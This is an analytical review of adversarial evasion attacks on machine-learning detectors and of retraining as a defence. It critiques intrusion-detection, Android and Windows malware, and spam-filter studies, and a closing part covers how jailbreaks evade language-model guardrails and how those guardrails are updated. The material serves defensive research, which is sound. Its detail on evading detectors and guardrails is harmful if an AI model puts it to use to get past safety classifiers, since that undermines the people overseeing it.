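On day n, the SVM missed every malicious flow and flagged about 70% of the benign ones. A day later, after retraining, the same attacks had no visible effect. Accuracy, precision, recall and F1 matched their pre-attack values to three decimal places in all six post-retraining results (three attacks on two days).

The results for day n are believable. For a linear model, FGSM already makes the most damaging change its limit allows, so PGD and BIM can't improve on it with the same limit. All three attacks should give the same result on the SVM, and they did, so the SVM results amount to one test, not three. PGD and BIM also gave almost identical figures on the ANN. elShehaby and Matrawy take the agreement between the attacks as a sign that retraining has a consistent effect, but it adds little evidence because the attacks are so similar.

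The recovery is much harder to explain. In the linear calculation, an outdated attack becomes less effective as more weights change sign. Suppose the malicious flows start between 1 and 4 points above the threshold. An attack that hides all of them on day n and none on day n+1 must lower the score by more than 4 points on the first day and by less than 1 on the second. If the 50 weights are equal in size and the flows start from the same scores on both days, at least 19 weights have to change sign overnight. An update on pooled data would not normally change a model that much.

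A few things could make such a large change more likely. Retraining can shift weight between two features that carry nearly the same information without affecting ordinary predictions, but the researchers had excluded such features. The new day's data may have been very different from the old, which could easily happen in a benchmark built from separate staged scenarios. elShehaby and Matrawy do not name the calendar days they used, so a reader can't check which scenarios each update added. The retrained SVM might also have placed malicious flows much further above the threshold, in which case a current attack of the same size might have failed too, but the researchers did not try one.

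A fault in the test could produce the same figures. The paper does not specify whether the researchers recalculated the scaling, reselected the features or drew new test flows each day. If they had fed values standardised on the old scale to a model that expected a new one, the detector would probably have made more mistakes on ordinary flows too, but its precision stayed at 0.996. Mixing up the order of the features should have caused even more mistakes. But if the researchers had accidentally given the later models the unaltered flows, the results would look just like those in the table.

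None of this proves a mistake. Anyone with the code could check quickly by confirming that the flows tested on day n+1 were the altered ones and comparing the 50 weights from each day. Until someone does, the move from 0 to 1 is weak evidence that retraining helps, even though it is the experiment's most striking result.

The samples were drawn at random, and the paper does not report whether the researchers kept day n's test flows out of the pool for later training. If they did not, later versions of all three detectors may have been tested on altered copies of flows they had trained on. With so many records, this overlap might have little effect, but it would make the test easier than an operator's real situation, in which the malicious flow is new.

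### Why the researchers think the attacks fail

elShehaby and Matrawy explain the recovery by movement of the decision boundary, the dividing line between what a model calls benign and what it calls malicious. Attacked inputs, they argue, usually lie close to this line, because the attacker tries to change them as little as possible. When retraining moves the line, many of these inputs end up back on the malicious side. To illustrate this, they reduced the 50 features to two dimensions with t-SNE, a method for drawing complex data on a flat page, and plotted the boundary and the data after each update. Both changed every time.

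This explanation fits attacks that stop once they cross the boundary. FGSM, PGD and BIM normally change an input up to a fixed limit, so many inputs may end up well past the boundary. The attack on the SVM must have moved most malicious flows some way past it, since even the flows that started furthest away evaded detection. Waseda and colleagues' tests on photographs showed a similar difference between the two kinds of attack.

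The plots also can't show whether the boundary moved in a way that affects the attack. A boundary can shift visibly while the gradients still point in much the same direction, in which case an outdated attack remains mostly effective. Gradient alignment, which Demontis and colleagues used, would measure this directly. elShehaby and Matrawy had every version of the model, so they could have calculated it for each detector and compared it with the recall on later days.

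### Current attacks and other missing tests

elShehaby and Matrawy built their attack against the model of day n and reused it on the models of days n+1 and n+2, without building new attacks on those later models. Their results on retraining therefore concern an attacker whose knowledge is one or two days old.

The day-n results do give some evidence about current attacks, though, because the researchers describe the day-n model as part of the daily routine, trained on data up to that day. Against an attacker who knew that model, the ANN missed about half of the malicious flows and the SVM missed all of them. Nothing in the experiment suggests that the next day's model would do better against an attack built on its own gradients.

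elShehaby and Matrawy justify the delay by saying that attacks on intrusion detectors are complex to prepare, so at least a day or two passes before the attacker strikes. The computation itself was much faster. Generating the attacks took from 7.2 seconds, for FGSM on the ANN, to more than half an hour, for PGD and BIM on the SVM. The delay must come from getting hold of the model and turning the numbers into real traffic. An insider who can copy the detector after every update could recompute the attack well before the next one.

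The test also had no control model retrained on old data with a new random seed. Some of the ANN's improvement from 0.513 to 0.880 may therefore have come from the seed rather than the new day's traffic. The SVM is a useful comparison because its training has a single best set of weights for any given data, so a new seed would matter only through the random sample of records. Training a second SVM on another sample from the same days would show how much of the recovery needs fresh data.

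The paper does not give ε, the limit on how far the attacks may move each feature. In the fifty-feature example, doubling ε let an outdated attack evade the retrained detector. The recall of 0.880 may therefore hold only for a small ε, and an attacker with a larger limit might still evade the new model most of the time. Results for several values of ε would show how quickly the protection disappears as ε grows. Without ε, it is also hard to judge whether the altered flows are plausible.

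That judgement matters because the researchers worked entirely in feature space, changing standardised feature values from the benchmark's files without producing any packets. Their paper explains that such changes can be impossible in real traffic, because a flag that is already 1 can't go higher, a packet length can't be negative, and some features have to change together. *Using Machine Learning in Network Security*, a set of slides by Matrawy (2025), gives examples from another of his group's tests. One attack changed a single machine's address, 172.31.66.5, to 172.31.66.0, which identifies a whole network and can't belong to a machine. Another moved a connection from port 443, the standard port for secure web traffic, to port 442, which a firewall would probably block.

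With such changes ruled out, the attack would probably have hidden fewer flows on day n. On later days, it would lose effectiveness slowly if the weights of the features a real attacker can change rarely reverse, but faster than the table shows if those weights move a lot from day to day.

Three days are also too few to show a trend, especially since the ANN's results worsen between the second and third. The days come from a benchmark recorded for research, so the changes between them reflect the order of the staged scenarios more than the gradual drift of a company's traffic. Earlier researchers found many faults in the benchmark's features and labels, and elShehaby and Matrawy agree with them. Verkerken and colleagues showed with a one-character change that near-perfect scores on the benchmark don't guarantee much.

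### A strong attacker against simple retraining

elShehaby and Matrawy chose a strong attacker and a simple defence on purpose. Their attacker somehow knows enough about the model to calculate its gradients, which they consider very hard to achieve against a real intrusion detector. They included PGD and BIM because other researchers recommend testing with strong iterative attacks as well as FGSM. The defence is periodic retraining on recent data, which takes less effort to run than a system that watches for drift and retrains when it finds some. If such basic retraining weakens such a well-informed attacker, it seems reasonable to expect at least as much from better methods against weaker attackers.

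The first half of that argument has some merit. The attacks did serious damage to the ANN and the SVM on day n, so at least for the ANN, the later recovery can't be explained by saying the attacks never worked.

Less informed attackers don't necessarily suffer more from retraining than the attacker in this test, who has full knowledge of the model on day n and only an old copy on the following days. An attacker who relies on a surrogate trained on other data already has imperfect gradients, and one more day of retraining may make them only slightly worse. Blind attacks don't use gradients at all, and elShehaby and Matrawy say that retraining will most likely not affect these attacks. They also say that blind attacks work inconsistently, but consider them the most practical kind of attack on intrusion detectors.

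More sophisticated retraining doesn't necessarily give more protection. Fine-tuning from yesterday's parameters, for example, may leave the model closer to the attacker's copy, and so could a method designed to keep updates smooth.

The researchers say their work shows only that retraining could reduce the effect of attacks, and that the benefit depends on the model, the data and how often the model is retrained. They warn that an intruder might slowly introduce malicious behaviour into the traffic that the detector learns to treat as normal. Daily retraining also needs a steady supply of labelled data, which are expensive to obtain even once.

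Their conclusion about retraining has become more cautious. The abstract of the 2023 draft says that retraining "can reduce the effect of adversarial attacks". Matrawy's slides from August 2025, which describe the research as in progress, say that it "may limit" such attacks, and the 2026 version says that it may limit some of them. The title, however, became stronger, changing from a neutral phrase about practicality to the claim that evasion attacks "remain impractical". The retraining experiment alone can't support a claim that broad, and the paper relies mainly on its separate analysis of what an attacker would need to know and do. In that analysis, elShehaby and Matrawy still identify three ways practical evasion might be possible, each with its own limits.

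No independent group appears to have published a replication. The same researchers presented preliminary findings from this work in a two-page conference poster, *The Impact of Dynamic Learning on Adversarial Attacks in Networks* (2023). *Dynamic Defenses and the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (Thomas, 2019) had already examined changing models as a defence against transferred attacks and described the field as emerging.

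The benchmark is public and the models are small, so repeating the experiment should not be difficult. The researchers offer their code on request. A replication could keep the three detectors and add attacks built using each day's model, a control without new data and several values of ε. It could also score every version on unaltered flows. Altering only the malicious flows would stop false alarms from counting as evasion.

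## What drift does to evasion, and what retraining restores

elShehaby and Matrawy measured recovery against an attacker with an outdated copy of the detector. Retraining can also hinder an attacker who copies every new version, because fresh data can raise the scores of unaltered malware. This matters most when the detector has aged and only just recognises new malware.

### How ageing makes evasion cheaper

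A malicious input's margin is the distance between its score and the detection threshold. Suppose the fifty-feature detector, when new, gives typical malware a margin of 4.0. A year later, malware authors have changed their tools, and typical new samples have a margin of only 1.0. The detector still catches them, so its detection rate on unaltered malware hasn't changed. But an attack that lowers the score by 2.0 now succeeds, when it would have failed a year earlier.

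If the operator retrains on recent labelled samples and the margin returns to 4.0, this attack fails again, even if the attacker recalculates it with the new weights. This assumes the weights haven't grown, since larger weights let the same change lower the score further. An attacker who can lower the score by 5.0 evades the detector when it is new, when it has aged and after retraining. Restoring the margin therefore protects against weak attacks but not strong ones.

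The attack success rate and robustness can give opposite impressions of such an update. Suppose an aged detector misses 50 of 100 malicious files and catches the other 50 with margins of at least 3.0. An attack that lowers scores by 2.0 hides none of those 50, so the attack success rate is 0% and robustness is 50%. Retraining then gives 20 of the missed files a margin of 3.0 and the other 30 a margin of 1.0. The updated detector catches all 100 files before the attack and 70 under it. Robustness rises from 50% to 70%, but the attack success rate also rises, from 0% to 30%, because it counts only files caught before the attack, and 30 of those now have margins below 2.0.

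Robustness is also an imperfect measure of evasion, because it falls when a detector misses more unaltered malware. Researchers have to report detection with and without the attack to separate the two effects.

### How fast detectors age

*LAMDA* (2025), a benchmark for studying drift in Android malware, attributes drift to changes in developers' practices, updates to Android's programming interfaces and, most of all, adaptation by malware authors. For example, the SoumniBot Trojan obscures its manifest, the file that declares an app's components and permissions, to avoid analysis.

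Malware can change substantially within a month. Li, Akil and Bertino (2026), in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, counted the families in Windows malware from a public daily feed between March and December 2024, excluding June. Each month, 27% to 50% of the families had not appeared in the preceding month in their data. An old detector may still catch a new family that shares code or behaviour with earlier ones, so these percentages are only a rough guide to how quickly a training set becomes outdated. Over longer periods, *McNdroid* (2026), a benchmark covering 12 years of Android malware, reports that changes in the malware make detection worse and also cause problems for methods designed to adapt.

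*Trident* (2026) describes the most common remedy, in which experts periodically label a selection of new samples and the operator adds these to the training set and retrains. This restores detection effectively, but labelling takes a lot of work because an analyst has to take the program apart by hand or run it in an isolated environment and watch what it does. *SEED* (2026), which concerns updating a detector with a limited number of labels, notes that fewer labels leave the model less to adapt with. Li and colleagues used 500 labelled samples per monthly update because, with fewer, the threshold needed to keep false alarms rare was so high that the detector became unusable.

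Catastrophic forgetting is a practical risk because, according to *SEED*, malware families often persist or return. *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* (2025) addresses the related problem of negative flips.

### Android apps from 2008 to 2020

*Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* (2026), from researchers at Birzeit University and the University of Central Florida, is one of the few studies to test ageing and evasion together. It uses KronoDroid, a collection of Android apps from 2008 to 2020. In one part of the collection, 41,382 malicious and 36,755 benign apps ran on real devices. In the other, 28,745 malicious and 35,246 benign apps ran on an emulator, which imitates a phone in software. According to *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026), the collection's 240 malware families include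 Airpush, which displays unwanted advertisements, and Boxer, which poses as an installer and secretly sends premium-rate text messages.

The researchers tested two kinds of features separately. The 166 static features indicate whether an app's package contains particular permissions and intents (requests for an action). The 288 dynamic features count the system calls an app makes while it runs. The seven target classifiers were a random forest, gradient boosting (which adds up many small decision trees), k-nearest neighbours (which compares an app with the most similar training examples), a CNN and three recurrent neural networks.

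For each training set, the researchers trained a surrogate logistic regression on data from the same period as the target models, built the attacks on it and then tried them on the targets. They used two attacks, FGSM and SPSA. SPSA estimates the direction of a harmful change by comparing the loss at pairs of nearby points, so it doesn't need an exact gradient. After each attack, the researchers rounded the features to valid values, which were 0 or 1 for static features and non-negative whole numbers for dynamic ones. They also limited how many features an attack could change and let each system-call count change by at most one.

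This attacker trains the surrogate on data from the same period as each target, so the attacks are current. In the table of attack version against model version, the results belong near the diagonal. The study did not test outdated attacks. The surrogate is a logistic regression, which is a crude copy of a random forest or a neural network.

The researchers compared five ways of training:

- Same-year training, with separate training and test apps from one year.
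- Cross-year training on a single year, with tests on other years and no update.
- Expanding-window training on all data up to a chosen year.
- Size-matched training on a sample of that history, intended to be as large as a single year's training set.
- Recent-window training on the latest three years up to the chosen year.

The study uses same-year performance as the baseline and calls the fall in adversarial accuracy from it RobustDrop. Adversarial accuracy here means the share of all attacked apps, benign and malicious, that a classifier still classifies correctly. It is not quite the same as robustness, because benign apps pushed towards "malicious" also lower it.

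The results for static features under FGSM were:

| Apps and training data | Clean accuracy | Adversarial accuracy | Attack success rate | RobustDrop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emulator, one year | 0.807 | 0.498 | 0.222 | 0.105 |
| Emulator, expanding window | 0.827 | 0.563 | 0.256 | 0.036 |
| Emulator, size-matched | 0.805 | 0.539 | 0.288 | 0.068 |
| Emulator, recent window | 0.807 | 0.508 | 0.298 | 0.105 |
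| Real device, one year | 0.861 | 0.596 | 0.182 | 0.096 |
| Real device, expanding window | 0.874 | 0.615 | 0.236 | 0.014 |
| Real device, size-matched | 0.865 | 0.642 | 0.188 | 0.036 |
| Real device, recent window | 0.860 | 0.530 | 0.278 | 0.068 |

For the one-year models, adding RobustDrop back to adversarial accuracy gives a rough same-year baseline of about 0.60 on the emulator and 0.69 on real devices. The researchers conclude that expanding-window retraining reduces the loss of robustness but doesn't eliminate it. Adversarial accuracy supports this conclusion for static features, with a gain of 6.5 percentage points on the emulator and 1.9 on real devices. But the attack success rate was higher than for the one-year models in every row with a longer training history, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that retraining reduces attack success.

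RobustDrop also sometimes makes retraining look better than it was. On real devices, the recent-window models had a smaller RobustDrop than the one-year models, but their adversarial accuracy, which an operator would care about more, was lower (0.530 against 0.596). This can happen because RobustDrop is measured against each training method's own same-year baseline, and the recent-window baseline was apparently lower.

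There are at least two possible reasons why adversarial accuracy and the attack success rate rose together. As in the example of the 100 files, a retrained classifier may classify more apps correctly but by thin margins, which makes them easy to flip. The surrogate's attacks may also have improved if it too learned from the larger training sets. On real devices, the expanding-window sets averaged 25,386 apps, compared with 3,747 for a single year. When the training sets were the same size, the attack success rate was almost unchanged, at 0.188 against 0.182, which fits this explanation. The emulator results fit less well, since the size-matched rate rose to 0.288, but the sets there were not equal in size, with 3,668 apps against 2,220.

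The measures also don't fully agree with each other. For one-year models on the emulator, accuracy fell from 0.807 to 0.498 under attack, so at least 38% of the correct predictions must have become wrong. The study defines the attack success rate as this share but reports 22%. Both figures can't be right for a single test set, but they could be if the table gives medians over several classifiers and years, because medians of related measures don't have to be consistent with each other. Either way, small differences between rows are weak evidence.

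### What the longer history adds

By the study's description, the expanding-window models do not have more recent data than the one-year models. For a cut-off of 2014, for example, the one-year model trains on 2014 and the expanding-window model on 2008 to 2014, and both are tested on later years. The comparison therefore mainly measures the value of keeping older data. The size-matched results suggest that a wider spread of years helps somewhat with static features even when the training set isn't larger.

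For models without updates, RobustDrop under FGSM tended to increase with the gap between training and test years. The rank correlation was 0.76 for static features and 0.68 for dynamic ones on the emulator, and 0.69 and 0.56 on real devices, where 1 would mean that every longer gap brought a larger drop. Retraining every year keeps the gap short, so this is reasonable evidence that frequent updates preserve adversarial accuracy, even against an attacker whose surrogate is equally up to date.

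But much of that benefit could come from better accuracy in general, since older models also got worse on unaltered apps. The researchers report that adversarial accuracy fell more steeply than clean accuracy in several cases, especially for models trained on early years with static features. They suggest that drift leaves new apps closer to the decision boundary, which matches the margin explanation, but they did not measure those distances and describe their results only as associations.

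Another of their results gives less support to the idea of shrinking margins. They divided the attack success rate on other years by the same-year rate. For one-year models with static features, the median ratio was 1.015 on the emulator and 0.999 on real devices, so among the apps that an unretrained model still classified correctly, FGSM typically succeeded about as often as in the training year. With expanding-window training, the ratios were 1.812 and 1.314.

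The dynamic features behaved differently:

| Apps and training data | Clean accuracy | Adversarial accuracy | Attack success rate | RobustDrop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emulator, one year | 0.743 | 0.728 | 0.003 | 0.180 |
| Emulator, expanding window | 0.605 | 0.572 | 0.031 | 0.227 |
| Emulator, size-matched | 0.539 | 0.491 | 0.026 | 0.234 |
| Emulator, recent window | 0.634 | 0.604 | 0.029 | 0.202 |
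| Real device, one year | 0.782 | 0.773 | 0.002 | 0.169 |
| Real device, expanding window | 0.693 | 0.666 | 0.026 | 0.187 |
| Real device, size-matched | 0.651 | 0.626 | 0.023 | 0.185 |
| Real device, recent window | 0.688 | 0.675 | 0.015 | 0.175 |

Here the longer history lowered clean accuracy by 14 percentage points on the emulator and 9 on real devices. The paper's general discussion says that expanding-window models were consistently more accurate on future years, but its later comparison notes that dynamic features don't always benefit from the longer history. The researchers suggest that outdated samples can dilute what a model learns about recent apps. If so, an operator who uses system-call counts might do better to discard old data.

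The very low attack success rates don't show that dynamic features are safe, because adding or removing one system call hardly changes an app that makes thousands of them. SPSA was even weaker. Rounding removed all of its changes to static features and 97% of its changes to dynamic features on the emulator, and it never succeeded in the cross-year tests. The researchers therefore base their main conclusions on FGSM.

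FGSM has the opposite problem with static features, because it may change some that a real attacker can't. If it switches off the permission to send text messages, the altered row of numbers no longer describes an app that could do what Boxer does. The researchers checked that each altered row was valid, but they did not build any modified apps. Their attacks may therefore overstate what a real attacker could do here. The simple surrogate probably has the reverse effect, since someone with the actual target could achieve more.

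### A freshly updated detector against strong attacks

Li and colleagues attacked updated versions of AdvDA, a detector that turns Windows program files into images and classifies the images. They trained it on malware from March to May 2024, then updated it each month from July to November with 500 malicious and benign samples from that month. They tested each version on malware from the following month.

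AdvDA stands for adversarial domain adaptation, but the basic version does not train on evasion attacks. "Adversarial" means that two parts of the network are trained against each other. One is trained to tell old samples from new ones, and the other to produce features that make them hard to tell apart. This helps the detector apply what it learned from the old labels to new malware. The monthly update therefore counts here as a form of fresh-data retraining.

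With full access to each updated model, PGD hid every malicious file it was used on, in all five test months, at all three false-alarm rates and at both attack limits, 2/255 and 8/255. The test included only files that AdvDA and eight hardened versions of it all detected, so these files probably had some of the widest margins. Recent data evidently did not give the detector enough margin to withstand a strong current attack.

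The experiment can't show whether updating helped, because the researchers did not attack a copy without the updates. An attack that made much smaller changes to the images might have found a difference. PGD altered the images' pixels, and nobody turned the altered images back into working programs.

A second attack, MalGuise, does produce working programs. It redirects function calls through added code, which includes instructions that have no effect and then returns to the original sequence. The attacker can't see inside the model but can obtain its confidence scores, and uses them to search for the most effective combination of changes. The file may grow by at most 5%.

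MalGuise hid an average of 13% of the malware from the updated detector, far less than PGD did, but the monthly updates may not be the reason. Li and colleagues attribute the low rate mainly to the model's design, which tends to ignore small local changes in an image. In their tests, MalGuise succeeded more than 90% of the time against MalConv, a detector that reads raw bytes and has no drift adaptation. The two detectors differ in both design and training, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of recent data. Running MalGuise on the image detector with and without its updates would isolate it.

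### Blind padding when the network has changed

Under the margin explanation, an aged detector may already be close to missing a flow, so even a crude change made by a blind attack could hide it. If retraining restores the lost margin, it may help against blind attacks more than elShehaby and Matrawy expect.

*When Adversarial Perturbations meet Concept Drift* (Apruzzese, Fass and Pierazzi, 2024) studies an attacker who tries to evade a detector without knowing that drift has weakened it. The study uses several years of raw traffic from an organisation with more than 300 hosts. According to elShehaby and Matrawy, the attack adds 1 to 100 random bytes to UDP packets, and to TCP packets marked for immediate delivery to the receiving program. It then recalculates the checksums so that the packets remain valid.

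The experiments cover periods of 8 days and 4 years, with 48 detectors in all. For each period, Apruzzese and colleagues compared padded malicious traffic with the same traffic unpadded, which separates the effect of padding from that of drift. Padding lowered the detection rate further in drift scenarios, but some changes backfired. The researchers call the combined effect of padding and drift an open problem.

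Padding's side effects could explain why it sometimes backfires. *A Novel Perturb-ability Score to Mitigate Evasion Adversarial Attacks on Flow-Based ML-NIDS* (2024) lists total bytes, average packet size and bytes per second among the features padding changes. If these changes raise a flow's score on one version of a detector and lower it on another, an attacker who can't tell which version is in use can't predict whether padding will help. Drift makes the outcome even harder to predict, because normal traffic may have become more or less like the padded flow.

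The same paper reran the published padding code on four detectors without testing drift. Its results show how much the outcome depends on the model and the protocol:

| Detector | Attack success rate, TCP | Attack success rate, UDP |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0% | 0% |
| SVM | 22.5% | 39.4% |
| Random forest | 0% | 0% |
| CNN | 0% | 38.4% |

All four detectors caught at least 99.7% of the unpadded malicious flows, but this did not guarantee protection from padding. Blind padding hid more than a third of UDP flows from the SVM and CNN, even without ageing. Retraining on fresh data might reduce that share, but only if it widens the detector's margins on those flows or makes it rely less on packet size.

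In a master's thesis from the University of Modena and Reggio Emilia, *Adversarial Attack contro Network Intrusion Detection System basati su Machine Learning*, Falco also found padding most effective on UDP. Falco altered packets in botnet and other malware traffic from 2011 and 2017, then recalculated the features. Delaying packets had little or no effect, partly because the delays rarely changed the features enough to matter. Applying the same changes directly to the features tended to overstate evasion compared with changing real packets.

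Blind changes can be more effective than adding a few bytes or a short delay, as the one-character change in the password-guessing test by Verkerken and colleagues showed. Retraining on recent traffic would probably help a detector catch such an attack only if that traffic included connections made with the new setting and labelled as malicious.

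## Retraining on attacks that were caught

A detector can learn from password-guessing flows made with an unfamiliar setting only if someone finds out they were malicious. The detector labelled them benign, so the correct label has to come from another source, usually some time later.

Suppose a spammer rewords a message on Monday and the filter lets it through. A recipient reports it on Wednesday, an analyst confirms it is spam, and the operator retrains the filter on Sunday with the message labelled as spam. The new filter may recognise the wording, but the trick worked for six days, and the spammer had designed it for a version of the filter that is no longer in use.

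Retraining on caught attacks falls between fresh-data retraining and adversarial training. Each caught attack adds a term L(θ, x + δ_old, y) to the ordinary training loss, where δ_old is the change that evaded an earlier version of the classifier. Adversarial training would instead use the worst change for the current θ. Caught attacks contain the changes attackers actually make to emails or files, which generated attacks can only approximate. But δ_old stays fixed while the model changes, so training on it doesn't directly prepare the model for attacks built against the new version.

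### Where the labels come from

Email users can report spam within minutes, but only if they recognise it. Intrusion detectors have no comparable source of labels, because ordinary users never see network flows.

Retraining is slower when it depends on analysts. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the security company Sangfor used to update its guardrail, a classifier that screens a language model's prompts and answers. Staff discovered an attack, triaged it, labelled new data, retrained the classifier and redeployed it. Each threat took from a few days to a couple of weeks, and the team could handle three or four new threats a month.

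Operators of malware classifiers can also wait to see whether other companies' antivirus products flag a file before labelling it. A new file that few products flag on its first day may be widely detected weeks later, after vendors have analysed it. Waiting makes the label more reliable, but it gives the attacker more time to use the file, and the example is older by the time the model is retrained on it.

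A separate detector can provide a label almost immediately if it has evidence that the main classifier lacked. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a system that screens both a language model's prompts and its answers to catch jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get harmful answers that the model would normally refuse. If the prompt check misses a jailbreak and the answer check catches it, the system stores the prompt for a later update. Most of the remaining delay is the wait for that update.

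### Evasions that never get the right label

A successful evasion gets a benign score from the detector, so labelling based on the detector's scores tends to leave it out. Many operators ask analysts to check inputs with scores close to the threshold, where the model's predictions are least certain. This finds attacks that barely crossed the threshold but misses those that crossed it by a wide margin. In the fifty-feature example, an ordinary update was most likely to stop the attacks that barely crossed. Retraining on the caught attacks may therefore mostly help the next model detect evasions it would have caught anyway.

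Evasions that nobody finds can do further damage if they enter the training data labelled benign. Suppose a filter misses 100 spam messages that use the same disguise, and 20 legitimate messages look much like them. Suppose also that the next filter will flag such messages only if more than half of the similar training examples have a spam label. The result depends on how many of the 100 get the right label and what happens to the rest:

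| Evasions labelled as spam | Spam share if the rest are labelled benign | Spam share if the rest are left out |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 of 120 (8%) | 10 of 30 (33%) |
| 30 | 30 of 120 (25%) | 30 of 50 (60%) |
| 70 | 70 of 120 (58%) | 70 of 90 (78%) |

If the operator treats every unreported message as benign, more than 60 of the 100 evasions need correct labels before the filter learns to flag them. If the operator trains only on messages that someone has checked, including the 20 legitimate ones, 21 correctly labelled evasions are enough. Checking is expensive, and it doesn't help with evasions that no label source can identify. If the 70 correctly labelled messages all use reworded text and the other 30 hide their text in pictures, the new filter may not learn to flag the ones with pictures.

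Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, tested an extreme version of this problem, in which a jailbreak detector labelled its own training data. They collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign prompts from February to December 2023 and gave the detector correct labels for the first month only. Each week after that, the current detector labelled the new prompts, and the researchers treated those labels as correct when they trained the next version on all the data so far.

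The self-labelled detector caught 99.7% of jailbreaks with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. A version retrained with correct labels did equally well, while one never retrained caught 95.8%. Self-labelling worked because the jailbreaks changed slowly. Each version recognised nearly all of the next week's jailbreaks, so few entered the training data labelled benign.

The benefit of self-labelled retraining disappeared when the detector started with only one week of correct labels. It then caught 97.5% of jailbreaks at a false-alarm rate of 1%, compared with 98.0% without retraining and 99.8% when retrained with correct labels. Detection also fell, from 99.8% to 97.8%, when Piet and colleagues went back to a full month of correct labels but retrained on only the more uncertain half of each week's prompts.

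Self-labelling is also unlikely to help with a sudden change. Piet and colleagues tested the self-labelled detector on two kinds of automatically generated jailbreak that did not appear in the dataset. Of the prompts that drew harmful answers, it caught only 10% of one kind and 14% of the other. They did not retrain on these prompts, but the detector would have labelled most of them benign, so the next version would probably have missed them too.

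A second monitor, which classified prompts by their effect on a language model, caught 51% and 79%. In the original data, it also found three quarters of the jailbreaks that had drawn harmful answers and evaded the main detector. But its false-alarm rate was about 1%. Piet and colleagues suggest using it to flag possible new threats for analysts, since it may not be accurate enough to retrain a classifier automatically.

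These results are more about drift than evasion. The researchers assumed that attackers did not know about the detector, so the jailbreaks targeted the language model behind it. They simulated about 3,000 of the jailbreaks by repeatedly sampling 76 templates from a website, weighted by popularity. Because the same templates kept recurring, the detector's own labels were probably more accurate than they would be against attackers who tried to evade it.

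An operator can instead look for inputs unlike the training data. *AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes a guardrail that updates itself when it detects an unusual prompt. The guardrail flagged 95.5% of unfamiliar jailbreaks as unusual and needed a median of two update steps to reach its best detection rate on a new attack.

Ming and colleagues later tested AdaptiveGuard on six new threats to Sangfor's guardrail. It never updated on two of them, both types of misinformation, because the text looked ordinary. On the other four, it marked only 20% to 60% of the examples as unusual. The misinformation was not strictly evasion, since nobody had disguised it to get past the guardrail, but an attack that made harmful text look ordinary would presumably go unnoticed too.

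### A spam filter trained on detected attacks

elShehaby, Kotha and Matrawy (2024), in *Introducing Adaptive Continuous Adversarial Training (ACAT) to Enhance ML Robustness*, proposed automating the loop with a separate attack detector. This detector examines the internal values that the main classifier computes just before its final answer, where a small change in the input often has a larger effect. It runs offline, so it doesn't slow the filter down. The filter took 12.58 seconds to classify 10,000 emails, while running both models on every email took 41.69 seconds. The attacks it finds go into the next round of retraining.

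The researchers tested ACAT on a neural spam filter trained on the Enron collection, a widely used set of real emails. The filter classified 98.07% of unaltered emails correctly. The researchers made 505 altered emails with TextFooler, a public attack that replaces words with similar ones until the classifier gives the wrong answer. The attack works in problem space, meaning it changes the text itself, and it needs only the filter's responses, not its parameters.

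The attack detector was 96.44% accurate, but this may be an overestimate. To balance spam and legitimate mail, elShehaby and colleagues duplicated some examples, increasing the set from 1,010 to 1,264, and then set aside 20% for testing. Copies of the same email could therefore have ended up in both the training and test sets.

Even if the figure is right, it was measured on a set in which about half the emails were attacks. The detector caught essentially all of the altered emails but also flagged about 7% of the normal ones. At those rates, a mailbox with 100 attacks among 10,000 emails would produce about 690 false detections, so only about one flagged email in eight would be an attack. A flag also only suggests that someone altered the email, while retraining requires a label saying whether it is spam. The researchers do not explain how an operator would get that label.

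They compared two ways to update the filter over three sessions. One was ordinary fine-tuning on the attack data. The other, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), adds a penalty for changing parameters that mattered for the old data:

L(θ) = L_new(θ) + (λ/2) · Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ,old)²

Here Fᵢ estimates how important parameter i was to the old model, and λ controls how strongly the penalty holds it in place.

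| Measure | Before retraining | After fine-tuning | After EWC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on test set with altered mail, session 1 | 69.70% | 94.54% | 86.66% |
| Accuracy on test set with altered mail, session 3 | 69.70% | 96.36% | 88.0% |
| Accuracy on unaltered training mail | 99.55% | as low as 97.81% | about 99.55% |

Nearly all the improvement came in the first session. Fine-tuning did better than EWC on altered mail but showed slightly more forgetting on ordinary mail, the trade-off one would expect from EWC's penalty. With five runs each, the 95% intervals on altered mail after session 3 are about 94.8% to 97.9% for fine-tuning and 86.5% to 89.5% for EWC. These intervals don't overlap, so elShehaby and colleagues' own figures don't support their claim that the difference is insignificant because the confidence intervals mostly overlap.

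The test set appears to have mixed altered and unaltered emails, so the 69.70% accuracy covers both. If half of the test emails were unaltered and the filter classified 98% of them correctly, then before retraining it classified only about 41% of the altered ones correctly. The altered emails also included legitimate mail, so some of the improvement may have come from fewer false alarms, as in elShehaby and Matrawy's intrusion test.

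The researchers built their attacks against the original filter and do not report rebuilding them for the updated versions, so the test used outdated attacks of the same type as the training examples. The result shows that the filter could learn to recognise these rewordings, but TextFooler might have found new ones that worked just as well against the updated filter.

The experiment had no control model retrained on ordinary recent mail or with a new random seed, so some of the attacks might have failed after any update. EWC keeps the parameters closer to their old values, which could explain part of its lower score. Retraining with both methods on unaltered mail and testing the same attacks would show how much of the gain came from the caught examples.

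elShehaby and Matrawy cite a version of ACAT for network intrusion detection that appeared at the IEEE International Conference on Communications in 2025. Such a method is more necessary for intrusion detection than for email, where recipients can report missed attacks.

Other work on intrusion detection suggests that an update may not need many examples. *Adapting Under Fire* (Rivas, Saika and colleagues, 2025) reports a 30% gain in accuracy after two or three updates with 25 to 30 samples each. But Rivas and Piplai warn that retraining works less well when attackers deliberately use diverse methods that cause abrupt changes.

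### From a few observed attacks to many variants

Most of the recent evidence on learning from a few caught attacks comes from language-model guardrails. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) gave several defences one successful example of each of six jailbreak strategies. Another language model then wrote similar prompts for other harmful requests, with up to 1,000 attempts per strategy. The researchers fine-tuned a guardrail on these prompts and benign ones, and set its threshold to keep the refusal rate unchanged.

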